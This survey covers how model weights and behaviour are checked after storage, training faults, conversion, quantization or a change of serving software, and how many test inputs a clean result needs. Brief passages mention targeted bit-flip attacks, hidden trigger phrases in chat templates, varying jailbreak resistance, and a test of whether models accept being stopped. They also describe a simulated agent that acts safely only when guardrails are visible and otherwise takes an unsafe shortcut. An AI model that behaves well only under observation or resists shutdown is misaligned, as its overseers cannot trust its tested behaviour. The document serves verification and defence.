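Many vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, contain an existing language model whose weights were either trained further or left unchanged. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared how the same bit flip affects a language model and the vision-language models built on it. They tested three language models, each with three vision-language models, and stored the affected tensor in INT8. They flipped one bit at a time and restored the original weights before the next flip.

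Wang and colleagues chose which bits to flip using five published methods for finding damaging ones, rather than at random. They took 64 bits from each method, or 320 per language model. They tested the models on 1,140 multiple-choice questions and recorded the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 30% counts as a 50% drop.

| Language model | Drop below 10% | Drop of 10% to 50% | Drop of 50% or more |
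|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 235 | 83 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 315 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 197 | 3 | 120 |

More than three-quarters of the flips lowered accuracy by less than 10%, even though the methods had selected them as potentially damaging. The scoring probably explains a large part of why Llama-2 looks much sturdier than Mistral here. Each question had four options, so guessing gets 25% right. Falling to that level is a relative drop of 47% for Llama-2, which scored 47.1% undamaged, and 61% for Mistral, which scored 64.1%. Llama-2's drop would therefore fall just short of the last column.

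The perplexity results support this reading. One of the five methods supplied 64 flips for Llama-2, and 61 of them raised the model's perplexity from 8.4 to more than 1,000, which made its predictions practically useless. Yet 63 of the 64 flips fell in the middle column of the table.

The vision-language models had to write their own answers, so guessing rarely helped. In each of the three built on Llama-2, 79 of the 320 flips cut accuracy by at least half, compared with two in Llama-2 itself. Guessing gives different accuracy on the two tests, so this roughly 40-fold difference doesn't measure how much more fragile adding vision made the model. The results do show that flips selected on a language model can remain damaging in models built on it, even though the weights may have changed since.

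A fixed perplexity limit can also reject intact models. Before any flip, the three vision-language models built on Gemma-2 had perplexities of about 97, 103 and 178 on plain text. Two of them would fail the limit of 100 that Liu and Chen used. A verifier should therefore compare a restored model's perplexity with the value recorded for that model rather than a general threshold.

Wang and colleagues also counted how often a damaged model gave the same answer. At least 14 flips made Llama-2 give one answer to more than half of the questions while its accuracy fell by less than 10%. For the flips that one method had selected, the repeated answer was usually "A". Other flips produced mostly blank lines. In Mistral, at least 31 flips cut accuracy by half or more without any answer becoming that common. Counting repeated answers can reveal damage that doesn't show in the accuracy score, and it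 needs no extra test questions, but it can't replace the score.

### Faults during training

Bits can also flip during a calculation while the stored weights stay correct. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected one to eight such faults per run into six language models as they answered test questions. Some faults had no effect, some crashed the program, and others changed the output without warning. When a model is answering requests, a temporary fault affects only the request being processed, but during training the wrong result can enter the saved weights.

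Large training runs regularly encounter silent data corruption. According to reports cited by Ma and colleagues, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated that it affected Gemini's training every week or two. Both companies could count only the events they noticed. Meta's run used about 16,000 GPUs, so it had about one such interruption per 400 GPU-years, and a small project may never experience one.

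Error-correcting memory doesn't prevent all silent data corruption. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026), the most common codes correct one flipped bit and detect two, but can miss three or more. They also protect only stored data, so they can't detect errors in the arithmetic.

To study real faults, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They ran identical training jobs on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines produced bit-identical results and any difference came from the hardware. In the first experiment, three of the faulty machines made no errors. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the values output by the attention layers were wrong, while on several others fewer than one in 100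 million were. The errors often came in bursts.

The errors at any single training step were small compared with the gradient, reaching about 5% of its size on the worst machine. Over a longer period of pretraining, the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's, although the loss stayed close. Some of the 15 machines initially passed the provider's tests and began to fail only after use in training.

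Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, measured how much such drift matters. They trained a language model with stable settings on 12 faulty machines and a healthy one. The final loss was 2.6745 on the healthy machine and 2.679 on the worst faulty one, a difference of 0.0045 (0.17%). The held-out-loss test in Tenstorrent's project had a tolerance of 0.2, more than 40 times this difference.

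Less stable settings made the faults more harmful. When Pei and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to ten times its default, training on one machine diverged. When they changed a different optimizer setting instead, the worst faulty machine finished with a loss 3.08% above the healthy machine's. One machine made no errors while training the default model but produced undefined values with a larger one. A machine that passes a test with a small model may therefore still fail with a large one.

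Altenbernd and colleagues helped explain these differences by flipping bits in the inputs to GPU matrix multiplications while training models with up to 1.3 billion weights. When they compared bit positions on their smallest model, only exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss, which fits the arithmetic for stored weights. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, did the most harm. They raised the size of the gradient from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and in a few cases to infinity. Faults in every kind of matrix multiplication also changed the final weights, often without affecting the loss. The injected faults were far more frequent than real ones, so the experiments can't be used to estimate how often training goes wrong.

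Xia and colleagues found more lasting harm from faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions. They corrupted 100,000 values at 1% of the training steps in two models of about 130 million weights. Faults in the queries and keys, the values that determine how strongly tokens influence one another, barely changed the loss at first but led to the largest differences at the end. Most other forward-pass faults caused bigger jumps in loss that faded. Altenbernd and colleagues saw little lasting effect from forward-pass faults, but their comparison was less sensitive because their undisturbed runs varied by about 0.006 in loss, while those of Xia and colleagues finished within 0.0005 of each other.

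Both teams propose defences that work only during training. Altenbernd and colleagues watch for suspicious updates and repeat the latest step when they find one. Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice, compare the results, and add lighter checks elsewhere, which slows training by 2% to 7%. A verifier cannot run these checks on a finished checkpoint and would need records from the training run to get this kind of evidence.

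### Comparing hashes between replicas

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one check that can produce such a record. Poolside, which develops AI models for programming, trained its larger Laguna model on 6,144 GPUs. Runs of this size keep several copies of the model, called replicas, which process different data. At each step the replicas combine their gradients and make the same update, so their weights should remain identical to the last bit. Poolside's software regularly hashes the weights of every replica and compares the results. A mismatch alone proves that something has gone wrong, so the check doesn't need a trusted hash from outside.

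Poolside uses these comparisons mainly to catch faulty GPUs. In one run, it found a machine that was silently miscalculating and had pushed the size of the gradient to about a million. The same machine had been used in earlier runs, where smaller values inside the model kept the symptoms subtle. Checkpoints from those runs may therefore contain its errors.

The comparisons also exposed software bugs. In one case, the program that saves and loads checkpoints converted some numbers unnecessarily, which left one replica with two optimizer settings in 64-bit precision while the others had them in 32-bit. The replicas' weights slowly diverged as a result. An ordinary loading test would probably have missed this, since each replica had a complete and plausible set of values.

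Identical replicas can still be wrong. If a faulty machine contributes a bad gradient, the replicas combine it with the others and all make the same bad update. Altenbernd and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal for comparing replicas, and it also applies to Poolside's method. An unusually large gradient may reveal the fault, as it did at Poolside, but a 5% error, like the worst that Ma and colleagues measured, probably would not.

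Comparing hashes between replicas can also miss damage when a run restarts. To reduce the load on its storage service, Poolside lets only one replica read the checkpoint and send the weights to the rest. If that replica reads damaged data, every replica receives the same damage and the hashes agree. To detect this, the program still has to compare the checkpoint's hash with the one recorded when it was saved.

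### What each check would catch

The table applies when the verifier has a trustworthy file hash and range limits recorded when the model was saved, and checks both after storage or transfer. The short test is a few dozen questions with known answers.

| Corruption | File hash | Range check | Short test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit of a stored bf16 weight | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Lowest mantissa bit of a stored bf16 weight | Yes | No | No |
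| Typical random flip in a stored INT8 weight | Yes | Almost never | No |
| Rare critical flip in a stored INT8 weight | Yes | Almost never | Usually |
| Chosen flip that keeps the weight in its normal range | Yes | No | If it ruins general accuracy |
| Flip in GPU memory after the file check | No | Only if repeated in memory | If the damage is severe |
| Training fault that ruined the model | No | Only with limits from a sound model | Yes |
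| Training fault that shifted the weights slightly | No | No | No |

A file hash catches every change to the stored bytes, but it doesn't show whether a bit flip is harmless or disastrous. That rarely matters if another copy is available, because replacing the file is easier than assessing the damage. If the only copy fails its hash check, range checks and test questions become more important. A short test can miss even an enormous weight if it affects only the embedding of a rare input token, since the test may never use that token.

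Bit flips after loading matter most for models that run for a long time or in harsh conditions. In *SAVE*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that flips in GPU memory can significantly reduce accuracy in safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars, industrial robots and satellites. Hashing the weights again in GPU memory, as Spoczynski and Melara propose, would catch a flip still present when the check runs.

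None of the three checks detects the slight shifts in weights that training faults cause, and it is not clear that these shifts make a model worse. When Pei and colleagues used stable settings, some runs on faulty machines ended with a loss equal to or lower than the healthy machine's. They had a healthy run for comparison, but most developers train a large model only once. Without the weights that fault-free hardware would have produced, those developers can judge their model only by its behaviour.

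## Experiments in which intact weights behave differently

Other experiments leave the stored weights intact and change the image-processing code, the framework, the serving program or the numerical precision.

### Image decoding, resizing and colour

A JPEG file stores an image as a mixture of wave patterns, which a decoder turns back into pixels. Some decoders use a faster approximate calculation, so two programs can produce slightly different pixels from the same file. Resizing adds further differences because programs can calculate the new pixels in several ways. For example, nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest old pixel, while bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of several.

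*SysNoise* (2023) reports tests of these differences on more than 20 vision models. The researchers trained each model with a fixed set of tools and then changed the decoder, the resizing method or the colour conversion at test time. They also changed some of the model's own calculations. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes.

| Model | Original accuracy | Decoder (average) | Resizing (average) | Resizing (worst) | Colour conversion | 8-bit weights | Worst combination |
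|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

MCUNet, a tiny model for microcontrollers, lost the most accuracy. With all the changes applied, ResNet-50 was less accurate than an unchanged ResNet-34, a smaller model of the same family. Changes that look harmless alone can reduce accuracy more when combined. Using 8-bit weights lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.06 points by itself, but by 1.09 points once the other mismatches were in place.

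The loss comes mainly from the mismatch between the resizing methods used in training and testing, not from using a poor method. A ResNet-50 trained on images resized with the Pillow library's bilinear method scored 76.6% when tested with the same method and 72.2% with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method. A ResNet-50 trained with nearest-neighbour resizing scored 76.0% with that method and 74.9% with bilinear. Recording only the method's name isn't enough, because libraries implement the same method differently. The first model's score fell to 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear method, which by default averages over fewer pixels than Pillow's when it shrinks an image.

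The colour test in *SysNoise* converted images from red, green and blue values to a video format and back, which introduces small errors. It did not cover the simpler mistake of swapping the red and blue channels, so the small losses in the table do not measure the effect of that mistake. The swap can happen because OpenCV loads colours in the order blue, green, red, while most models expect red, green, blue. A verifier can check for it by passing a pure red image through the preprocessing and seeing which channel is high.

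Models that locate objects in a picture were more sensitive to other details. One detector, a Faster R-CNN built on ResNet-50, scored 37.4 out of 100 on a standard test and lost 10.7 points when the researchers combined all the changes. Using a different rounding rule for the size of a pooling layer's output lowered the score by 3.1 points alone, and adding one pixel when calculating the boxes around objects lowered it by 2.4. Changing the decoder had almost no effect.

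*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) describes an earlier test set that stores images as arrays of numbers after decoding and resizing. A verifier can store inputs the same way to help locate a fault. If a restored model reproduces its recorded outputs for the stored arrays but not for the original image files, the preprocessing has changed and the model is probably intact.

### Converting a model between frameworks

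Moving a model to another framework means rewriting its list of operations. The usual intermediate format, ONNX, has its own operators, and a converter replaces each of the model's operations with one or more of them. For example, PyTorch's "max" operation, which can return both the largest value and its position, becomes two ONNX operators. The weights normally stay the same, but a wrong replacement changes what the model computes.

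Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, examined 200 resolved bug reports for the converters from PyTorch and TensorFlow to ONNX. The converter crashed in 56% of them, and in 33% it produced a valid model that computed the wrong function. About three-quarters of the faults were in the step that replaces the operators.

Bug reports cover only the failures that users noticed, so the researchers also ran the converters themselves. They took 1,761 real models that had both a PyTorch and a TensorFlow version and generated 3,544 artificial ones with unusual combinations of operations. They compared each model's outputs before and after conversion. Of the 2,593 real-model conversions that ran, 20 (0.8%) gave mismatched outputs.

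The artificial models did much worse. Of the 1,244 that ran after conversion, 320 (26%) gave mismatched outputs. For the TensorFlow converter alone, it was 220 out of 263. Jajal and colleagues give a mismatch rate of 9% because they include models that never ran after conversion in the total. Nearly all the mismatched models contained sequences of operators that never appeared in the correctly converted ones, so a standard architecture is much safer to convert than a novel one.

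Part of the gap may come from the testing. The researchers ran real models on sample inputs supplied by the models' owners, and artificial models on 100 random inputs each. They also counted any output difference of 10⁻⁷ or more as a mismatch. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are further apart than that, so a harmless difference in the last bit could count as a mismatch. The tool that generated the artificial models uses a looser limit of 10⁻³, and Jajal and colleagues say that nobody has established the right one.

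A conversion that works for one checkpoint may fail for another. When the researchers tried to convert 305 checkpoints of T5, a language model, through TensorFlow, 183 came out correctly and the others failed to convert or load. The researchers couldn't find out why.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 256 and 512 are two apart, and 257 rounds to 256. Therefore

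(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

GPUs usually add in 32-bit precision and round to 16 bits afterwards. This makes the errors much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

Each output of a language model's layer is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU splits the sum among many parallel threads and then adds up the partial results. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, the order of addition in fast GPU routines depends on the shape of the data. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size is part of that shape. Because the order of addition affects rounding, a request may get slightly different logits when it shares a batch than when it runs alone, even though the other users' text doesn't enter its sums.

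The difference matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.07 and 20.05 round to 20.125 and 20. If another order of addition gives 20.06 and 20.07 instead, they round to 20 and 20.125, and the other token has the higher logit. This happens even with greedy decoding, which involves no randomness because it always picks the token with the highest logit. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text can diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes.

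More precise numbers make such ties rarer. In the same range, neighbouring values are about 0.016 apart in FP16, another 16-bit format, and about 0.000002 apart in 32-bit precision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The variation in output almost disappeared with 32-bit precision, which doubles the size of the weights.

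The same tests found more variation in reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. The length of their output could alone explain much of this. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a 100-token answer would have a 1% chance of diverging, and a 10,000-token answer would have a 63% chance. A restored language model may therefore word an answer differently without being faulty, and statistical tests for comparing models have to allow for this.

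### The same language model in different inference software

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much the serving program affects a model's results. They ran five language models on five popular programs and on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which was the reference. They used FP16 weights, greedy decoding, one type of GPU and one request at a time, and applied the chat template themselves so that the programs couldn't format the prompts differently. The table shows the percent accuracy of three of the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

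| Model | Transformers | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | Ollama | SGLang | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 61.9 | 78.2 | 78.3 |

Most programs produced scores close to the reference on this test. The largest gap was 16.6 points, when the DeepSeek model ran on Ollama. Ollama also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about ten points.

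Rounding is an unlikely explanation for the DeepSeek result. Ollama's answers differed from the reference on 27.4% of the problems, and its accuracy was 16.6 points lower. This means that between 16.6% and 22% of the problems went from right to wrong, and at most 5.4% went from wrong to right. Random rounding differences would probably have produced a more even split. The file format is also an unlikely cause, because llama.cpp, the program on which Ollama is built, used the same kind of file and nearly matched the reference. Pape and colleagues trace the differences in their experiments partly to the programs' default rules for adjusting logits, which a user can correct, and partly to numerical changes caused by speed optimizations.

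Many of the other differences were too small to interpret. GPQA Diamond, a science test, has only 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. Pape and colleagues found that two models switched places on this test when run with LMDeploy, but the new leader was ahead by only one question.

Repeating a test on the same program may not reveal that a restored model behaves differently from the original. Most programs gave exactly the same GSM8K score with all twelve random seeds, including Ollama when its score was 16.6 points too low. The verifier therefore needs results from the original inference stack for comparison.

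The choice of program can also affect safety. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its restrictions varied by 8.9 points between programs. The results of a developer's safety test on one program may therefore not apply to a customer who uses another.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran a similar comparison with three small models. They used greedy decoding and averaged the size of the change over 14 measures, each scored from 0 to 1. LangChain, a toolkit that passes prompts to the model, changed Llama's scores by 0.049 on average, although it used the same weights and underlying engine as the reference and differed only in how it handled the prompt.

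In the same experiments, vLLM matched the reference almost exactly for Llama and Gemma but differed by 0.025 for Qwen. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this difference to the order of arithmetic in vLLM's GPU routines. A default setting that applies only to Qwen could also explain it, since the same routines hardly affected the other two models. In either case, a program that reproduces one model faithfully may not do so for another.

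### Quantized models that keep their accuracy

Quantization deliberately changes nearly all of a model's weights by storing them at lower precision. Developers usually check a quantized model by measuring its accuracy, which often changes little. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization methods with the original 16-bit model on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers "flipped" from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one method, which stored the weights in 8 bits and kept the values passing through the model at 16, caused almost no flips.

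Gains and losses can cancel in the accuracy score. If *L* is the share of answers that go from right to wrong and *G* the share that go from wrong to right, then

flip rate = *L* + *G*, and change in accuracy = *G* − *L*.

*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) uses the same definitions for quantized models that answer questions about images.

The gains nearly match the losses, even though a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options. A small disturbance is more likely to change the answer when the gap is small, and the gap is usually smaller when the model is wrong. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of that model's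 right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

Suppose the model originally gets 650 of 1,000 questions right. About 33 right answers become wrong and 46 wrong answers change. If half of those 46, or 23, become right, accuracy falls by one point, but 56 answers have flipped between right and wrong and another 23 have moved from one wrong option to another.

This balance isn't guaranteed. One 8-bit method changed 36.4% of the right answers and 55.2% of the wrong ones given by another language model, Yi-34b. If the model originally got more than about 60% right, its accuracy must have fallen, even if every changed wrong answer became right. Several 4-bit methods changed far fewer of this model's answers, so the number of bits is a poor guide to the damage.

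More recent models also keep most of their accuracy at lower precision. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that five models lost at most 3.1 points on any of four tests when the researchers reduced the models' precision from 32 bits to as few as 4. The margins of error overlapped in every case, so a standard evaluation would not have flagged any of the losses. But the 4-bit versions of two Llama models and Mistral-7B scored lower than the originals in all twelve comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.4 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Comparing the two versions' answers question by question would be more sensitive than comparing their accuracy scores.

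Perplexity has the same weakness because it is an average. If quantization raises the log-probability of some correct tokens and lowers that of others by the same total amount, perplexity doesn't change. Dutta and colleagues saw roughly this pattern on Wikipedia text. They also found that models with many flips wrote noticeably worse answers in conversation, as judged by GPT-4.

Flips don't always mean a worse model. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) examines a measure of how far a quantized model's probabilities have moved from the original's. The measure consistently predicted how many answers would change, but only sometimes predicted whether they would get better or worse. Ordinary tests may also miss some losses. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that quantization can destroy a model's safety training while leaving its accuracy and perplexity almost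 unchanged.

### Restoring an inexact copy on purpose

Facebook, now Meta, quantized the checkpoints of the recommendation models that choose content for its users. These models often take up terabytes, and the company needed frequent checkpoints because long training runs often fail. *Check-N-Run* (Eisenman, Matam and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that trained models in 32-bit precision but stored their weights in 2, 3, 4 or 8 bits.

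The system divided the range of each group of weights into equal steps and stored the nearest step for each weight. If the weights in a group run from −0.3 to 0.3, two bits allow only the values −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so a weight can be off by up to 0.1. Eight bits allow 256 values, which reduces the largest error to about 0.0012. For the smaller sizes, the system also narrowed the range when this reduced the overall error.

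The company accepted only accuracy losses below 0.01%, because even a tiny decrease would reduce user engagement and revenue. Each restore introduced new rounding errors, so the number of restores a run could undergo within that limit depended on the precision.

| Bits per stored weight | Restores within the limit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Up to 3 |
| 4 | Up to 20 |
| 8 | More than 100 |

The system used a run's expected length and the number of machines to estimate how many times the run would fail, and chose the number of bits accordingly. If the run failed more often than expected, the system switched to 8 bits. Combined with storing only the weights that had changed, this reduced the data written by a factor of 6 to 17.

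A file hash would confirm that such a checkpoint had not changed in storage, but the restored weights would differ from those in memory before the failure. A verifier who demanded an exact match would therefore reject every restore. As in the experiments of Rojas and colleagues, training continued after each restore, so the accuracy figures don't show that a model restored from a two-bit checkpoint could be used without further training.

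### Who decides what is acceptable

Facebook could set its own limit because it trained, stored and used the models and bore the consequences of any error. Usually these roles belong to different people, and a change that saves money for one may cause problems for another.

An operator who finds an accidental preprocessing mismatch should restore the settings used in training. If the hardware's built-in decoder or resizing method is fixed and makes this impossible, the operator has to measure the loss of accuracy on that hardware and decide whether the application can tolerate it. The developer can also prepare the model for a mismatch by varying the resizing method during training. *SysNoise* trained ResNet-50 with a resizing method chosen at random for each step, and the model scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six methods tested.

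People generally accept rounding differences in exchange for fast inference. Those who need exactly repeatable outputs, for instance to investigate a disputed decision, can keep the hardware, software and batch size the same and use GPU routines that always add numbers in the same order, though this is usually slower.

Whoever deploys a model chooses whether to quantize it, but someone else may rely on its answers. If a hospital approved a 16-bit model based on its test results, that approval does not cover a 4-bit version with the same average score, because the new version may give wrong answers for different patients. The hospital should decide whether to accept the new version, using evidence from its own cases.

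Customers of a hosted model have the least say in how it is configured. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for detecting secretly substituted models, honest providers choose different decoding settings and default instructions, usually without documenting them. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which configurations count as legitimate. *API-TAIL* used 16 to 19 in each of its main tests. It included penalties that discourage repetition because a developer's own service applied one. It treated services that advertised 8-bit floating-point weights as ordinary but put those with 4-bit weights in a separate group. Another auditor could reasonably choose a different cutoff, so a customer who needs a particular precision should have it written into the contract.

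## What a set of test inputs can and cannot show

A verifier can learn much about a loaded model by running it on test inputs and judging the outputs. This requires only black-box access, and it works without a trusted copy if somebody knows the right answers. How much passing the test proves depends on the number of inputs and where they came from.

### How many tests a clean result needs

Suppose a fault shows on a fraction *p* of the inputs a model receives. A randomly chosen input misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence of seeing the fault at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

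*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation 3/*p* works for small *p* because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. A verifier needs 2,995 tests for a 95% chance of detecting a fault that affects one input in 1,000. With only 100 tests, the verifier would miss it about 90% of the time.

By the same formula, a verifier who sees no failures in *n* tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence, 300 clean tests put the rate below about 1%. A model that passes 3,000 tests could still fail once in 1,000 requests, or 1,000 times a day in a service that handles a million requests daily.

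Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in the test set. A language model that picks tokens partly at random may give a harmful answer to a query even if it gave a harmless one when tested. The researchers estimated the chance of a harmful answer for each test query, mostly from the model's own token probabilities. They took the ten highest values, rescaled them so that they should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, and extended the line. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and because it uses only ten values, it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set.

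Similar test inputs provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions about whether a model accepts being stopped or modified, each in six paraphrases. If a model always treats the six paraphrases alike, 180 answers without a failure provide only as much evidence as 30, and they rule out failure rates above about 10% rather than 1.7%. Kaplan therefore treats the question as the unit in the statistics. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for error bars that accounts for groups of related questions.

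### Inputs that the tests leave out

The formula covers only failures on the kinds of input that the verifier tests. If a fault never shows on those inputs, *p* is zero there and every test will pass. Ordinary test questions miss the altered chat templates of Fogel and colleagues for this reason, and there are far too many possible trigger phrases to try them all. Tests can also miss accidental faults. For example, a thousand short questions won't reveal a fault that affects only long documents.

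A verifier can correct for a test set whose mixture of inputs differs from that in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes sorting the tests into classes, estimating how often each class occurs in use, and weighting the results accordingly. Suppose 90% of the tests are short and 10% are long, and the model fails on 1% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones. Its failure rate on the test set is 2.9%. If half of the real inputs are long, the expected failure rate in use is 10.5%. The correction can't work for a class with no tests, because there is no result to weight.

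*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simulated agent that must avoid lava to illustrate the problem. Every test includes blue guardrails, and the agent behaves safely when it sees them. Without the guardrails, it takes a shortcut through the lava. More tests with guardrails would only confirm that the agent is safe when guardrails are present.

### Equal scores from different models

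Training can produce many models that score equally well on a test but behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), because the training data and the test don't determine which of these models a developer gets. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. Accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

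The researchers then tested the same 50 models on altered ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated images | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

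A model's ImageNet score barely predicted its performance on the altered images. D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences among ten models for detecting eye disease, whose performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. Ten models for classifying skin conditions also varied more within some skin types than overall, although for most skin types chance could explain the extra variation.

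A restored model can reach the recorded score without being the same model. If someone restored the wrong one of these 50 classifiers, its ImageNet accuracy would look right. But pairs of them disagreed on an average of 16% of ImageNet images, so comparing the restored model's predictions for 18 random images with the recorded ones would reveal the mistake with about 95% probability.

### Total scores and individual answers

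The same advantage appears when a verifier wants to know whether a model has got worse. Suppose a model answered 80% of 1,000 questions correctly before it was saved and answers 78% correctly after it is restored:

| | Right after restoring | Wrong after restoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before saving** | 740 | 60 |
| **Wrong before saving** | 40 | 160 |

A verifier who has only the two totals has to treat them as independent samples. The standard error of the difference is then

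√(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22/1,000) ≈ 0.018

The fall of 0.02 is only about 1.1 standard errors, well short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so it could easily be chance.

But both scores come from the same questions. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the questions whose result changed. If *b* answers turned wrong and *c* turned right, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4

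This is just above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version that tests only for a decline. If the restored model is equally good, each changed answer is as likely to have turned right as wrong, and the chance that 60 or more of 100 turned wrong is about 2.8%. An exact test for a change in either direction gives 5.7%, so the evidence for a decline is borderline.

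The evidence that something has changed is much stronger. If the outputs should be identical, even one changed answer needs an explanation, and here there are 100. That is too many even if the verifier allows for rounding. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same language model, or ran it on other hardware or software, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At the higher rate, the verifier should expect about 28 changes in 1,000 questions.

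Dutta and colleagues proposed judging quantized models by the number of changed answers, but Kübler and colleagues argue against this. Two 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B changed 8.7% and 9.0% of the answers, but only the second lost accuracy, by 0.79 points. Their argument is sound when the verifier wants to know whether a model has got worse. If a restored model should compute the same function as before, however, both versions should fail the check.

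The number of questions needed to detect a decline depends on how many answers change. By Kübler and colleagues' formula, detecting a one-point fall with 80% probability takes about 6,200 questions if 10% of the answers change, and about 1,240 if 2% change. They also shortened a 12,032-question test by almost half by running the original model ten times with some randomness and dropping the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The shorter test kept more than 85% of the answers that quantization changed. A badly loaded model might fail precisely the questions that the original always got right, so a verifier should keep some of those.

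On about 25,000 questions, the fall of 0.79 points would have had about a 1 in 60,000 probability of occurring by chance. Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a fall of 0.3 points in a larger model, but the evidence for that is weaker. They ran three tests and raised an alarm if any of them gave a probability below 5%, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. The lowest probability for the larger model was 2.5%.

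A small test set can hide large changes. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compares language models at different precisions on tool-use tasks. Reducing one model from 8 to 4 bits changed the result on 12 of 67 tasks, eight in one direction and four in the other, so the difference was not significant under McNemar's test. That doesn't show that the two versions were equivalent, since their results differed on 18% of the tasks.

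### Answers that get worse after an update

Researchers call an answer that turns from right to wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied updates to image classifiers, divides the number of negative flips by the number of all test inputs. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides the number of negative flips by the number of answers that were originally right. The 60 answers in the example above give a rate of 6% by the first definition and 7.5% by the second.

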